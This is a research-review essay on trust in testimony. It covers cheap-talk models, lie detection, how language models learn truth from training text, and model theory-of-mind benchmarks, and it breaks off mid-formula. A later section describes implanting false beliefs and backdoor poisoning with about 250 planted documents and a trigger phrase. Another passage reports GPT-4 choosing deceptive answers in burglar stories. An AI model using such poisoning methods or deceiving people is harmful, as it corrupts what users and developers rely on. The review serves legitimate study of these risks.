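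The seller whose machine lies exactly on the boundary between two ranges must be indifferent between the two messages, or some sellers near the boundary would switch. With the boundaries written as θ₀, θ₁, θ₂ and so on, this requires:

θₙ₊₁ = 2θₙ − θₙ₋₁ + 4b

Each range is therefore wider than the one below it by 4b. When b is 0.05, at most three ranges are possible, running from 0 to 0.13, from 0.13 to 0.47, and from 0.47 to 1. The seller can in effect say "poor", "decent" or "excellent", and "excellent" covers more than half the scale. The number of possible ranges falls as b grows, and once b reaches 0.25 the seller can convey nothing.

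Talk can achieve no more than this under these assumptions. There is always also a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the buyer ignores everything the seller says and the seller has no reason to choose one message over another. But Sobel and Crawford show that, under some further assumptions, if the two sides settle on the most informative equilibrium, the buyer does better the closer the seller's preferences are to the buyer's own.

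A seller who wants a sale whatever the quality is a worse source of information than any of these. Wolitzky gives this as a case in which babbling is the only equilibrium, because if one message made a sale more likely, every seller would send it. On this analysis, the seller's "buy" carries no information, whereas the 0.51 in the worked example suggests it carries a little.

However, even this seller can be informative when comparing products. In an example that Wolitzky takes from Chakraborty and Harbaugh, a seller has two products and gains equally from selling either. The seller has no reason to lie about which is better, so the buyer can believe the comparison. With values drawn at random from the same range, the chance of a sale rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and both sides benefit. A buyer in the vacuum shop might therefore learn more by asking which of two machines is better than by asking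 whether one is good, provided the commissions are the same.

In most real speech, speakers have some reason not to lie. Sellers may dislike lying, or fear a lawsuit or damage to their reputation. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a continuum from cheap talk, where nothing discourages lying, to verifiable disclosure, where speakers can withhold information but cannot lie. The closer a claim is to verifiable disclosure, the less a listener needs to know about the speaker's motives to believe it, although they may still wonder what the speaker has left out.

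### Reading faces and reading incentives

People could also try to spot the dishonest seller by watching and listening. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined results from 206 documents in which 24,483 people without special training or equipment judged whether strangers were lying. In a typical study, 41 people each judged 16 messages of about 52 seconds each, all from different speakers.

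People judging whether speakers were lying were right 54% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. They correctly classified 61% of truths but only 47% of lies, so they accepted the other 53% of lies as true. These rates give a d′, a measure of discrimination, of about 0.2, which is very low. When they called a statement truthful, they were right about 54% of the time, so their judgment that a speaker seems honest should hardly change anyone's mind. The best of the 292 groups for which Bond and DePaulo had a percentage score reached 73%.

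People may fail to catch lies because they look for the wrong signs or because the signs are too faint. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) tested both explanations in four meta-analyses, one of which covered 66 behavioural cues in 153 samples. Bond, Howard and colleagues (2013) summarise the result in *Overlooking the Obvious*, saying that people generally attend to the right cues, but that these cues are only very weakly related to lying. If so, practice at reading faces wouldn't make people much better at catching lies.

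Bond and colleagues suspected that a speaker's circumstances would reveal more than their behaviour. They asked 32 students to describe either their favourite or their least favourite high-school course, and let them say they had liked or disliked it. One answer let the student leave at once, and the other meant watching a clock for another 15 minutes. All 32 gave the convenient answer, which was a lie for half of them.

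Other students then judged who had lied. Those who saw only the instructions that each speaker had received were right 97% of the time. Those who saw only a video of the speaker describing the course were right 58% of the time with sound and 51% without it. In one experiment, judges who saw the instructions and then a silent video were right 76% of the time, apparently because they let the speaker's manner override the instructions, which were an almost perfect clue. Judges who saw the instructions and a video with sound were right 99% of the time, so people don't always make this mistake.

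The judges could reach 97% only because they knew from the instructions which course the speaker was describing, so they already knew the honest answer. They could predict from the incentive what the speaker would say, and had only to compare that with the honest answer. The result therefore doesn't show that incentives alone reveal the truth. Someone who knew only that a student would escape the clock by saying "I liked it" would have learned nothing about the course from hearing those words, because every student with that incentive said them, making the likelihood ratio 1.

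A buyer is in this second position. They ask the seller about the machine because they don't know whether it is any good. They can predict from the commission that the seller will praise it, and they can use that knowledge to decide how much weight to give the praise, but they can't tell from the commission alone whether the praise is true.

Bond and colleagues also acknowledge that few real-life incentives would make everyone comply, so in that respect the experiment was unusually favourable to judging by incentives. But the incentive was also very mild, and many people have much more to gain from a lie than 15 minutes away from a clock.

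### How well the model fits people's judgements

Oktar and colleagues first tested their model on 77 people, using the credit-card recommendations described earlier. The two larger experiments in *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* had 626 and 555 participants and added recommendations of houses and medical treatments. Each participant judged 16 combinations of speaker and incentive, and rated how much each speaker cared about them and how attractive each incentive was. The researchers fed those ratings into the model and compared its predictions with the participants' judgements.

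In the first of the larger experiments, the speaker's gain was unrelated to the listener's. Average judgements across the 16 combinations correlated with the model's predictions at 0.96 for credit cards, 0.94 for houses and 0.99 for medicine. Trust fell as the incentive rose, but less so when the speaker was benevolent, as in the worked example.

Averages hide a good deal of disagreement, though. The mean correlation for individual participants was 0.60, and for about 15% of them the correlation was zero or negative. A much simpler rule, benevolence minus incentive, did as well as the model. It explained 31.9% of the variation in all the judgements, compared with 31.7% for the model, which had three adjustable parameters. The model was better only at predicting how the effect of an incentive shrank as benevolence grew. This experiment alone is therefore weak evidence that people reason about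 why speakers say things, rather than just trusting speakers less when they earn money.

The second experiment separated the two explanations by using shared incentives. The speaker and the listener split the referral bonus, or the doctor's payment depended on past success in treating patients. Larger incentives raised people's trust, as the model predicts, whereas the simple rule still predicts that they lower it. The model's predictions correlated with average judgements at 0.96 in all three scenarios, while the simple rule's correlated at −0.59, −0.21 and −0.49.

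A rule that added the incentive instead of subtracting it would fit the second experiment's results, but no single rule of this kind fits both experiments. People might switch between simple rules depending on the situation, but they would then have to notice whose interests the money serves. The researchers excluded 83 people who hadn't understood that the payoffs were shared, so the result applies to people who did understand this.

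These experiments test only whether people combine motives sensibly. The model takes each participant's own opinion of the speaker as given, without checking whether it is right. The cards and houses were also imaginary, so no judgement could turn out to be true or false. The same limits apply when Wu and colleagues use the model as a standard for evaluating language models.

People's judgement looks worse in studies where the questions have a correct answer. In *Can epistemic vigilance explain the underuse of social information?*, two players answered the same questions in turn, and the second saw either the first player's advice or, by "spying", the first player's real answer. Competition made the advice less honest and reduced its influence, as the model would predict. But people in such experiments often give too little weight even to information that would help them. In *When a helpful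 bias is unhelpful*, Alister, Ransom and Perfors (2026) had people guess the size and position of a rectangle using clues from informants with different intentions. They found limitations in the participants' reasoning when the clues were random or deliberately misleading.

### Interested speakers who are right

Bond and colleagues give the example of a man on trial for murder who denies the crime. He has a strong motive to deny it whether he is guilty or innocent. His denial is therefore weak evidence, but it would be a mistake to treat his interest in acquittal as evidence of guilt.

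In the worked example, learning that the seller earns a commission lowers the listener's confidence from 60% to 51%, which is still above the 50% they started from. If independent tests had already made the buyer 90% confident in the machine, the seller's praise would leave that figure at about 90%. A buyer who dropped to 30% on discovering the commission would be ignoring good evidence from the tests, which the commission doesn't affect.

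The exception is when the incentive itself is a clue to quality. In the first experiment by Oktar and colleagues, people's ratings of a card recommended by a stranger fell below the neutral point, meaning they thought it worse than other cards. This could be an overreaction, or it could be sensible if people suspect that only the issuer of a bad card needs to pay $1,000 for each new customer. The version of the model for the second large experiment can represent this suspicion because it includes a number, which can be negative, for how closely the speaker's gain goes with the listener's.

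Benevolence can also mislead. According to the first line of the model, a benevolent speaker has a reason to bring about what is good for the listener. That means telling the truth in the vacuum example, but not in the case of the grandmother's family.

Listeners can also misjudge the motive. Someone who mistakes the friend for the seller ends up at 0.51 instead of 0.86, and someone who mistakes the seller for a friend makes the opposite error. The speaker's manner may not help, since Bond and DePaulo found that people look more deceptive when they are motivated to be believed. An honest person with a lot at stake may seem like a liar. Oktar and colleagues suggest that mistakes about motives could help explain political polarisation. If each party's supporters think the other side's experts are selfish, the two groups can hear the same testimony, reason about it in the same way, and still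 move further apart.

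## Do models simply absorb whatever is repeated most?

The argument that language models can't track truth assumes that a model weighs a claim by how often it appears in the training text. To test this, a researcher needs training text in which true and false claims appear equally often.

### Scattered errors and shared ones

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, built a training text from 5,000 mathematical problems. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. Krestnikov trained small models from scratch only on this text and measured how much probability they assigned to each solution.

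The usual test compares the correct solution with a single wrong one, which is unfair when errors can take many forms. Suppose half the answers to 7 × 8 in a text are 56 and the other half are wrong in ten different ways. A model that merely copied these frequencies would give 56 a probability of 0.5 and each wrong answer 0.05. The correct answer would win every comparison, even though the model had no preference for it. Krestnikov therefore added up the probabilities of all the wrong answers that the error-making program could have produced:

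share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + sum of P(each wrong answer)]

A model that only matches frequencies scores exactly 50% on this measure, however many forms the errors take. Krestnikov compared random errors with errors produced by applying one false rule to every problem of a given type.

| Parameters (weights) in the model | Correct share, random errors | Correct share, one false rule |
|---|---|---|
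| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% |

At 86 million parameters, the correct answer had a real but modest advantage over random errors. The usual test would have exaggerated this advantage, since the correct answer won 87.4% of the one-to-one comparisons. Smaller models spread a lot of probability over answers that weren't in their training data, which lowers their scores, so their low figures don't show a preference for error.

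The correct answer had no advantage over the false rule at any size. The scores fell slightly below 50% mainly because the false solutions were a little shorter, and models tend to assign more probability to shorter text. When Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length, the scores rose to between 46.7% and 49.3%.

Frequency mattered both when errors followed a single false rule and when they were random, but in different ways. The model favoured the false answer in 72% of pairs when the false rule supplied 60% of the solutions, and in 90% when it supplied 80%. But with four random errors for every correct solution, the correct share was still 36.1%, well above the 20% expected from frequency alone.

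Krestnikov began with the idea that a correct method takes less storage than thousands of unrelated mistakes, but withdrew two experiments that had seemed to support it after finding that they mostly measured the bias in the usual test. Whether the model could predict the error did matter. In models of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, the share of correct answers was 54% to 57% when the wrong answers were chosen at random, but only 43% to 45% when a digit in the problem determined them. Even then, the correct answer remained more probable than the particular wrong answer in the text, so the models' predictions may just have become less certain.

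Training may partly cancel out the mistakes of honest vacuum cleaner reviewers, because they make different ones. But nothing in these results suggests that it would filter out a paid campaign that repeats the same false claim everywhere. Models would therefore do worst where speakers share a reason to mislead.

Small models trained on mathematics provide only limited evidence about large ones, and Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models. Nothing else in the small models' training text contradicted the false rule, whereas a false claim on the web often conflicts with other pages. But many facts are also less predictable than mathematics, because a model has no rule for working out who won a race or which vacuum cleaner breaks down. In a test on Wikipedia paragraphs, Krestnikov replaced names consistently, turning every "France" into "Japan", and again found no preference for the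 true version. For one false rule in mathematics, the correct answer did come out slightly ahead, at 55.6%, and Krestnikov could not explain why.

### A learned record of reliability

If a model cannot tell the sources of two consistent stories apart, we would expect it to treat the stories equally. Hargadon's essay claims that models keep no record of who has been honest, but in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) found something close to such a record.

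Researchers further trained a pretrained model with 2.8 billion parameters in two stages. They gave famous people meaningless aliases, so that "xyz" might stand for Cleopatra. In the first stage, the training data contained definitions of the aliases and, separately, questions and answers about them, such as what xyz did for a living. Every definition carried one of two tags, random six-character strings that stood for two sources. Definitions with the reliable tag always agreed with the answers, while those with the unreliable tag never did, so relying on the unreliable ones would have made the answers harder to predict.

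The second stage contained only definitions of new aliases, with the same two tags. Nothing in this stage showed which source was right. Yet when the researchers asked about the new people, the model's answers followed the reliable source's definitions more closely. The difference was small but statistically significant. It must have come from what the model had learned about the sources' records, because the tags had no meaning of their own.

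The effect became noticeable at 1 billion parameters and grew with model size. This may be partly because the task requires a model to have learned facts about the people, and larger models have learned more of them. The effect also depended on how reliable the tags were. When each source was right half the time, the model treated them alike. When the better source was right 95% of the time, the model absorbed even that source's false definitions more than the true ones from the worse source, a mistake people can also make when they rely on reputation.

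One result fits badly with the idea of earned trust. The researchers included a third tag that first appeared in the second stage. On direct questions such as "What is the name of xyz?", the model did better with definitions from this unfamiliar source than with those from the reliable one. The researchers could not explain this, although definitions from the reliable source gave better results when they combined the two stages into one.

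The model doesn't need to represent motive to do any of this. A random string has no motive, and the model had no information about whether the source that was usually wrong was lying, joking or badly informed. Krasheninnikov and colleagues even reproduced the effect in an image-recognition network trained on grids of handwritten digits, which surely has no concept of a speaker.

The tentative explanation is that the first stage changes how the model learns. After that stage, training on a definition from the reliable source adjusted the weights in a direction closer to the one that would improve answers about that person. A probe on the model's activations during questions could not recover which tag had introduced an alias, so the model probably was not retrieving the source as it answered. If so, a source's track record affects what the model learns, but the model does not store who said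 what. Such a model might have trouble discarding an old claim if the source turned out to be a liar.

A record of past accuracy is also slow to register a change of motive, such as when Joan starts selling her own Japanese prints.

### Agreement with the majority

In that experiment, the questions and answers showed which source was right. Ordinary training text has no such answer key, so a model can check a source only against the other text. *Formality is Favored* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024) tested what models do in that case, using 1,000 invented people, each with two conflicting biographies in different styles. Each version appeared in the same number of texts. After training, a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters gave more probability to the newspaper-style version than to the novel-style one in 63.9% of tests. It favored newspaper style over social media style in 60.7%, and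 the version with good spelling over the one with bad spelling in 59.5%.

A model's preference for formal, carefully spelled text is sensible if such text is more often right. But the researchers showed that the preference depends on how well a kind of text agrees with other text. They made up two groups of newspapers and had one group agree with most of the other biographies. When the two groups later disagreed about new people, with one report from each side, the model favoured the group that had agreed with the majority. The researchers also removed the model's preference for newspaper style over novel style by giving both equal support from other texts, and reversed it by having nine in ten of those texts agree with the novels.

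Even if a model doesn't count how often a claim appears, it may judge the claim's source by how often that source agrees with others, so repetition can still affect what the model accepts. This method works well when sources make independent mistakes. But if one manufacturer pays for ten thousand pages about a vacuum cleaner, those pages will support one another, and the lone tester who reports a broken motor may look unreliable.

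Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, proposed that models group truthful authors together, building on Andreas's idea that models infer who is writing. In a toy experiment, they trained a small network on equations by several authors, who used either the right or the wrong meaning of some invented operators. When some authors were reliable about every operator and others about none, the network could predict how a truthful author would use an operator it had never seen that author use. When each author was right about a different set of operators, it could not do this consistently. Truthful sources therefore must have something in common for a model to recognise them as a group. A seller who is honest about everything except the product on sale doesn't fit neatly into either the truthful or the untruthful group.

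They also tested Alpaca, a chat model from 2023, on questions that invite popular misconceptions. Training it on true answers to some of the questions raised its truthfulness on the rest from 39% to 74%, although the two groups of questions had no facts in common. Training on false answers lowered it to 10%, and training on ordinary trivia did not help. Part of the gain may have come from the style of the test, where "no" is often the right answer. On a second set of misconceptions, training on true answers raised the score only from 54% to 59%, a gain within the margin of error.

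Owain Evans, who co-wrote *Truthful AI*, has suggested how such tendencies could produce true answers. Evans thinks that when a model answers without writing out any reasoning, its answer resembles a vote among remembered texts. The texts that count most are those that are relevant to the question and those that resemble sources that gave true answers when developers trained the model for accuracy. The result can be better than most people's answers because independent errors cancel, but it will be poor when nearly all the sources share a bias. Like most people, a model can correctly say that Fermat's Last Theorem is true without having assessed the proof. Evans calls parts of this account speculative and expects written reasoning to have more influence on the answer when a model uses it.

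### Planting claims in larger models

Reasoning does not necessarily undo what a model learned in training. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false claims in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, one at a time, by training it on 40,000 invented documents per claim. One claim was that professionals bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. Afterwards, the model used the false temperature in recipes and in code for a smart oven, and defended it when another model argued against it. So the model had accepted the claim and was not merely repeating it. The researchers also implanted six claims in a reasoning model, and telling it to think critically and at length made almost no difference.

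A claim's plausibility and the variety of documents stating it mattered, as well as repetition. Claims that contradicted basic science, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law, were harder to implant and less stable. The probability the original model gave a false claim predicted fairly well how successfully training would implant it. With the number of documents fixed at 40,000, paraphrases of a single text were enough to make the model repeat a claim when asked about it directly, but more varied documents made it much more likely to apply the claim to related problems. A campaign that placed the same falsehood in news stories, textbooks and forum posts might therefore do more damage than one that copied a single advertisement.

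Larger models adopted the false claims at least as readily as smaller ones. But a model that repeats a planted claim may still retain the truth. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) found that models trained to assert falsehoods still represented the true facts internally, to varying degrees.

An attacker may not need to control a large share of the training text to change how a model behaves. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted documents in pretraining data to make models produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. The attack's success depended much more on the number of planted documents than on their share of the training text. About 250 were enough for models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, and planted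 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training text.

This does not show that 250 pages can convince a model that a bad vacuum cleaner is good. No other text taught the model a different response to the secret phrase, whereas other text usually contradicts a false claim. Slocum and colleagues typically needed 2,000 to 10,000 documents to implant a claim, even in concentrated training after pretraining. Planted beliefs can last, however. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which attackers controlled 0.1% of the pretraining text and the effects, including manipulated beliefs, survived post-training.

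### Warnings and labels

A human reader who learns that a document is fake can disregard it. Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of each training document saying that someone had written it to make language models believe something false, but this weakened the model's belief in only the most implausible claims. When they showed the model such documents in a prompt and asked whether they were trustworthy, it easily identified them as untrustworthy. In training, it either did not judge the source or absorbed the claims anyway. Attributing the claims to famous institutions, invented ones or none made no difference.

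*Negation Neglect* (Mayne, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in newer models, including GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2.5. Models trained on documents that called a claim false, or labelled it as fiction, came to believe the claim. One claim was that the singer Ed Sheeran had won Olympic gold in the 100 metres. According to a news account, *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false*, the effect persisted when the documents were attributed to a debunked conspiracy site. Corrections that gave the true facts helped more but still left the average belief rate at 39.9%.

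These results seem to conflict with the experiment on tagged sources, possibly because believing statements with the unreliable tag made later answers harder to predict, so training penalised it. Ignoring a warning at the top of a page carries no such penalty, because a model that learns the claim can still predict the rest of the page perfectly well. Mayne and colleagues argue that models can learn to respect the warning, but that this solution is unstable and further training tends to undo it. The experiments with warnings also used concentrated sets of documents about a few claims. In pretraining, a hoax appears alongside pages that describe the world correctly, so warnings may matter less there than the rest of the text.

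One form of instruction did keep a model from adopting false claims. Slocum and colleagues trained the model on conversations in which it was told that the claims were false and that it should pretend they were true. After training, it gave the true answers when that instruction was absent. The researchers suspect that it had learned to play a role, which left its ordinary answers unaffected.

Developers could also make sources easier to tell apart. As *The SMeL Test* (2025) points out, pretraining normally mixes documents without labeling their sources, so models must distinguish sources mainly by superficial stylistic features. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes a simple alternative in which developers put each document's web address in front of it for most of pretraining, then leave the addresses out at the end. This improved models with 600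 million to 8 billion parameters. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) likewise found that models learned to predict text faster with the addresses.

Tests with addresses scrambled into meaningless codes suggest that the labels help mainly by showing which documents share a source. A model would need that information to track each publisher's reliability, but it could not learn from a code alone which publishers have something to sell.

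## Can models work out what other people believe and want?

A source's track record shows how often it has been right, but not what its author wants from readers. Inferring what the author wants takes theory of mind, and the argument from motives rests on the assumption that language models lack this ability or cannot use it. Researchers have tried to test this assumption with tasks borrowed from psychology and, more recently, with games.

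### The false-belief task

The best-known test is the false-belief task. In the classic version, Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves the room. While she is out, Anne moves the marble to a box. The test-taker must say where Sally will look for the marble when she comes back. The correct answer is the basket, because Sally does not know that Anne has moved it. A test-taker who considered only where the marble is would say the box. If Sally had watched Anne move it, considering her beliefs and considering only the facts would lead to the same answer, so the task distinguishes the two approaches only when Sally's belief is false. Liars try to produce false beliefs like Sally's, as when a dishonest seller misleads a buyer.

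The psychologist Michal Kosinski reported in 2023 that recent language models passed false-belief tasks. Tomer Ullman, also a psychologist, replied that trivial changes to the stories made a GPT-3 model fail. For example, a wrong label on a transparent container should fool nobody, but the model still predicted that a character would believe the label.

*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan et al., 2024) compared GPT and Llama models with people. One test used stories about faux pas, in which a speaker says something hurtful without knowing a crucial fact. Llama 2 70B answered perfectly when asked whether the speaker knew, but the correct answer was always "no", so a model could get full marks by always giving that answer. The researchers therefore wrote new stories in which the remark suggested that the speaker knew, that they didn't, or neither. The results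 showed that Llama 2's superiority over people was illusory.

Newer models handle most alterations, as de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn found in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026). They tested GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok 3 mini. All four passed the classic task, and only Grok 3 mini made any errors on a harder version about what one character thinks another believes. The researchers then used Ullman's principles to write new stories that could not have been in the models' training data. In one, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, closes it and labels it "nike shoes" himself. Claude, with written reasoning switched off, answered that Jake believed the box contained shoes, but corrected itself when asked why. It did much better on the altered stories with reasoning switched on.

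Nearly every model still failed on two kinds of alteration. In one story, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and Lin moves it to a suitcase while Adu is at school. In its reasoning, Claude identified this as a classic false-belief task and concluded that Adu would look on the chest. But a flower on a suitcase is in plain view, so Adu would presumably see it when he walked in. De Haan and colleagues suggest that the difference is obvious only to someone who pictures the scene. Claude may also have been following the familiar plot of the classic task.

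Other results show a large improvement between generations. An experiment in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tested models for the "curse of knowledge", people's tendency to assume that others share their knowledge. The models had to estimate how likely a character was to look in each of several containers. GPT-5 was almost perfect and showed no sign of the bias. The older GPT-4o-mini gave the correct container a probability of only 12% to 35%, apparently because it based its answer on where the object could be rather than where the character thought it was.

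### From knowing to predicting

A listener who knows what someone believes must still use that knowledge. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tests these two abilities separately, using 1,147 two-sentence stories with three questions each. In one story, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The questions are whether Mary is likely to know about the mould, whether she will pay for the chips or report them, and whether paying would be reasonable. The correct answers are that she doesn't know, she will pay, and paying is reasonable.

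The stories never state that Mary failed to notice anything, so a model has to work out for itself that nobody can see through the can. Language models drafted the stories, and the researchers kept only those that three human checkers all found valid. Gu and colleagues have since added newer models to their results:

| Model | What the character knows | What they will do | Whether it was reasonable |
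|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

Every question has two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%, and models that scored 15% or 25% were consistently wrong. They judged Mary as though she knew about the mould, even though, when asked directly, they said she did not. The problem does not necessarily disappear as models become more capable, since GPT-5 did worse than the older o1-preview on both harder questions. People answered questions about a sample of 50 stories, and their accuracy fell much less from one question to the next.

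This kind of mistake can lead a model to misjudge speakers. One group of stories is about second-hand goods with hidden flaws. If a seller calls a vacuum cleaner reliable and it breaks down within a week, the seller may have lied or not known about the fault. A model that assumes everyone knows what it has read in the prompt would take an honest mistake for a lie.

Gu and colleagues tried several other wordings of the judgement question on three models, but no score rose above 30%. This suggests that the low scores weren't just due to models reading the question in a way that makes buying mouldy chips unreasonable whatever Mary knows. Accuracy improved much more when the prompt reminded the model of its own answer about what the character knew. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy rose to 96.9% on behaviour and 84.1% on judgement, and GPT-4o's rose to 82.8% and 42.2%.

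Telling the models to think step by step was less effective. In one story, Emily carries a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside, and her neighbour sees her. GPT-4o reasoned at length that the neighbour would keep a safe distance and call animal control, without considering whether the neighbour knew about the snake. All three models averaged over 94% across the benchmark when given both a reminder and an instruction to think about what each person was aware of.

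Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, tested how far such help can go with three small models of 7 to 20 billion parameters. Llama 3.1 8B recognised what characters knew 99.4% of the time, but predicted their behaviour correctly only 28.9% of the time. A reminder raised its accuracy on behaviour to 63.2%, and briefly training it on a related question with its answer raised that accuracy to 69.7%. Showing the model answered examples in the prompt also improved its predictions of behaviour, but lowered its accuracy on judgements from 26.2% to 14.0%. The size of the gap between recognising a mental state and using it depends heavily on the test. It was much smaller on another benchmark, and on a third, one model was better at using mental states than at recognising them.

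### Correcting a user who is mistaken

A model may also confuse what a person believes with what is true. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) tested this with statements such as "I believe that humans only use 10% of their brains", followed by a question about whether the speaker believes it. The answer is yes, although the claim is a myth. The researchers later extended the study to 24 models, again using 13,000 questions, and Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) summarises the results. Models often corrected the user instead of acknowledging the belief.

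GPT-4o recognised a user's own belief 98.2% of the time when the belief was true and 64.4% of the time when it was false, according to *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth* (Dolan, 2025). DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from over 90% to 14.4%. GPT-4o and later models recognised false beliefs 95% of the time when the prompt attributed them to someone else, such as Mary, but 62.6% of the time when the user stated them in the first person.

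In Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025), the computer scientist James Zou, who led the research, takes this as evidence that models lack a "complete or consistent mental model" of the user. The contrast with Mary makes it hard to argue that models cannot represent a false belief at all. They might represent users less well than third parties, or they might habitually check whatever a user tells them. Suzgun and colleagues suspect that training for accuracy and helpfulness has made models too ready to correct people.

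Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts*, found strong evidence of the habit. They gave ten open-weight models the same kind of question with 18 different expressions of belief. In about 43% of the responses whose reasoning they sampled, the model mainly checked whether the claim was true. When the claim was false, those responses were right 25.1% of the time, compared with 75.8% for the others. Averaged over expressions such as "I think" and "I suppose", accuracy on false beliefs rose from 48.3% to 80.7% when the models were told not to check facts, and fell to 37.2% when they were told to check them.

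The habit also explains a reversal. When users introduced a claim with "I seriously doubt that", models were better at acknowledging the doubt if the claim was false. A model would make this pattern of errors if it judged whether the claim deserves doubt instead of whether the user doubts it.

The instruction may have done more than stop the fact-checking. The correct answer to every question was "yes", so making models more agreeable would also have raised their scores. About a fifth of the answers about false beliefs were still wrong. But the test requires very little theory of mind, since the user has just stated the belief and the model only has to repeat it. When models fail such an easy test but succeed with Mary, the cause looks more like a habit of fact-checking than an inability to understand the user. The habit may even help someone who wants protection from false claims, because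 a model that checks every claim is less likely to accept a false one just because the user believes it.

### Inferring what people want

Sally's belief is false, but nobody in her story has a reason to deceive anyone. Many benchmarks also leave out motives. *DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 earlier benchmarks, seven of which cover only beliefs. Some newer ones include direct questions about motives, such as why a character and an accomplice lied to someone in *TactfulToM*, a benchmark of white lies.

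Models are good at explaining motives in short stories. De Haan and colleagues gave their models stories in which characters lie, pretend, joke or tell white lies, and asked why the characters said what they did. Every model explained all of these correctly, but a few made mistakes on double bluffs, in which someone expects the other side to expect a trick. In one story, a clever child playing hide-and-seek decides that a shed is too obvious a hiding place, then hides there anyway. Some models considered a double bluff but concluded that the child just chose the shed for its better cover.

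The AI ethicist Thilo Hagendorff had tested older models on both kinds of deception in 2024. In the simple stories, a burglar asks which room holds a valuable object, and the model has to choose where to send him. GPT-4 chose the misleading answer about 99% of the time. In the harder stories, someone has warned the burglar to expect a lie, so only the truth will mislead him. GPT-4 chose the true answer about 71% of the time when it reasoned step by step. These stories state what the burglar wants, whereas a listener usually has to infer a real seller's motive from what the seller says and does.

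Shrestha, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Infer Human Actions and Motives?*, tested that kind of inference with two games. In one, the Social Prediction Game, the model repeatedly predicts the choices of another player, which depend on motives such as greed or dislike of risk. The best models predicted almost as accurately as people. But people's predictions improve as they work out the player's motives, while the models' predictions did not improve over the rounds. Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the models did not detect patterns in the player's choices.

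The second game, the Inspection Game, tested whether models could apply what they had learned about a player when that player faced a new situation. People can do this, but the models could not. This ability matters for listeners. A buyer who has watched a seller push the most expensive vacuum cleaner on everyone should be wary when the same seller recommends an extended warranty, even if the buyer has never heard the seller discuss warranties. A model that learned only how often the seller's claims about vacuum cleaners were true would have no basis for that caution.

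Models have been more successful in simulated nuclear crises. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.2 played against one another and predicted their opponents' moves each turn. Each move had a score on an escalation scale, where all-out nuclear war was 1,000. Claude's predictions missed by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. The models took their opponents' reputations into account, although GPT-5.2 systematically underestimated how aggressive its opponents would be. Since the opponents were also language models, the results may not apply to human motives.

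Yadav and colleagues tested 14 models on real human conversations, including counselling sessions and attempts at persuasion. Given four descriptions of a speaker's beliefs, desires, intentions or other mental states, most models chose the best one at least 80% of the time. The models then received only the descriptions and had to choose which of four continuations belonged to the conversation. Most scored around or below the 25% expected from guessing, but Gemini 3 Pro averaged about 83%. Giving weaker models Gemini's written reasoning raised their scores by up to 76 points.

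That second task is artificial, because people rarely have to predict a conversation they haven't heard. Many of the people who checked it also found it hard, and the researchers discarded nearly half the items. But two specialists, a professional counsellor and one of the researchers, came close to a perfect score on 20 of the remaining items, so those items seem to have correct answers.

Models can also be too confident about motives. *What Did They Mean?* (2026) describes how models interpreted ambiguous social situations. In 63 of 72 responses, they used words such as "maybe" but still organised their advice around one interpretation. They aligned with the narrator's account in 36% of first-person stories and 19% of third-person ones. A model may therefore agree with a user who is convinced that a friend recommended a vacuum cleaner for selfish reasons, even when the evidence doesn't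 show whether the user is right.

### Predicting a partner and adapting to one

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that most theory-of-mind benchmarks measure the wrong thing. They distinguish literal theory of mind, which is predicting what someone will do, from functional theory of mind, which is using that prediction to choose one's own actions. People who can do the first usually do the second as well, so psychologists can often test prediction alone. They argue that we can't assume the same of language models.

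Their main example is Rock, Paper, Scissors against an opponent who plays the same move for 100 rounds. They measure the cost of failing to adapt as regret:

regret = Σₜ (r*ₜ − rₜ)

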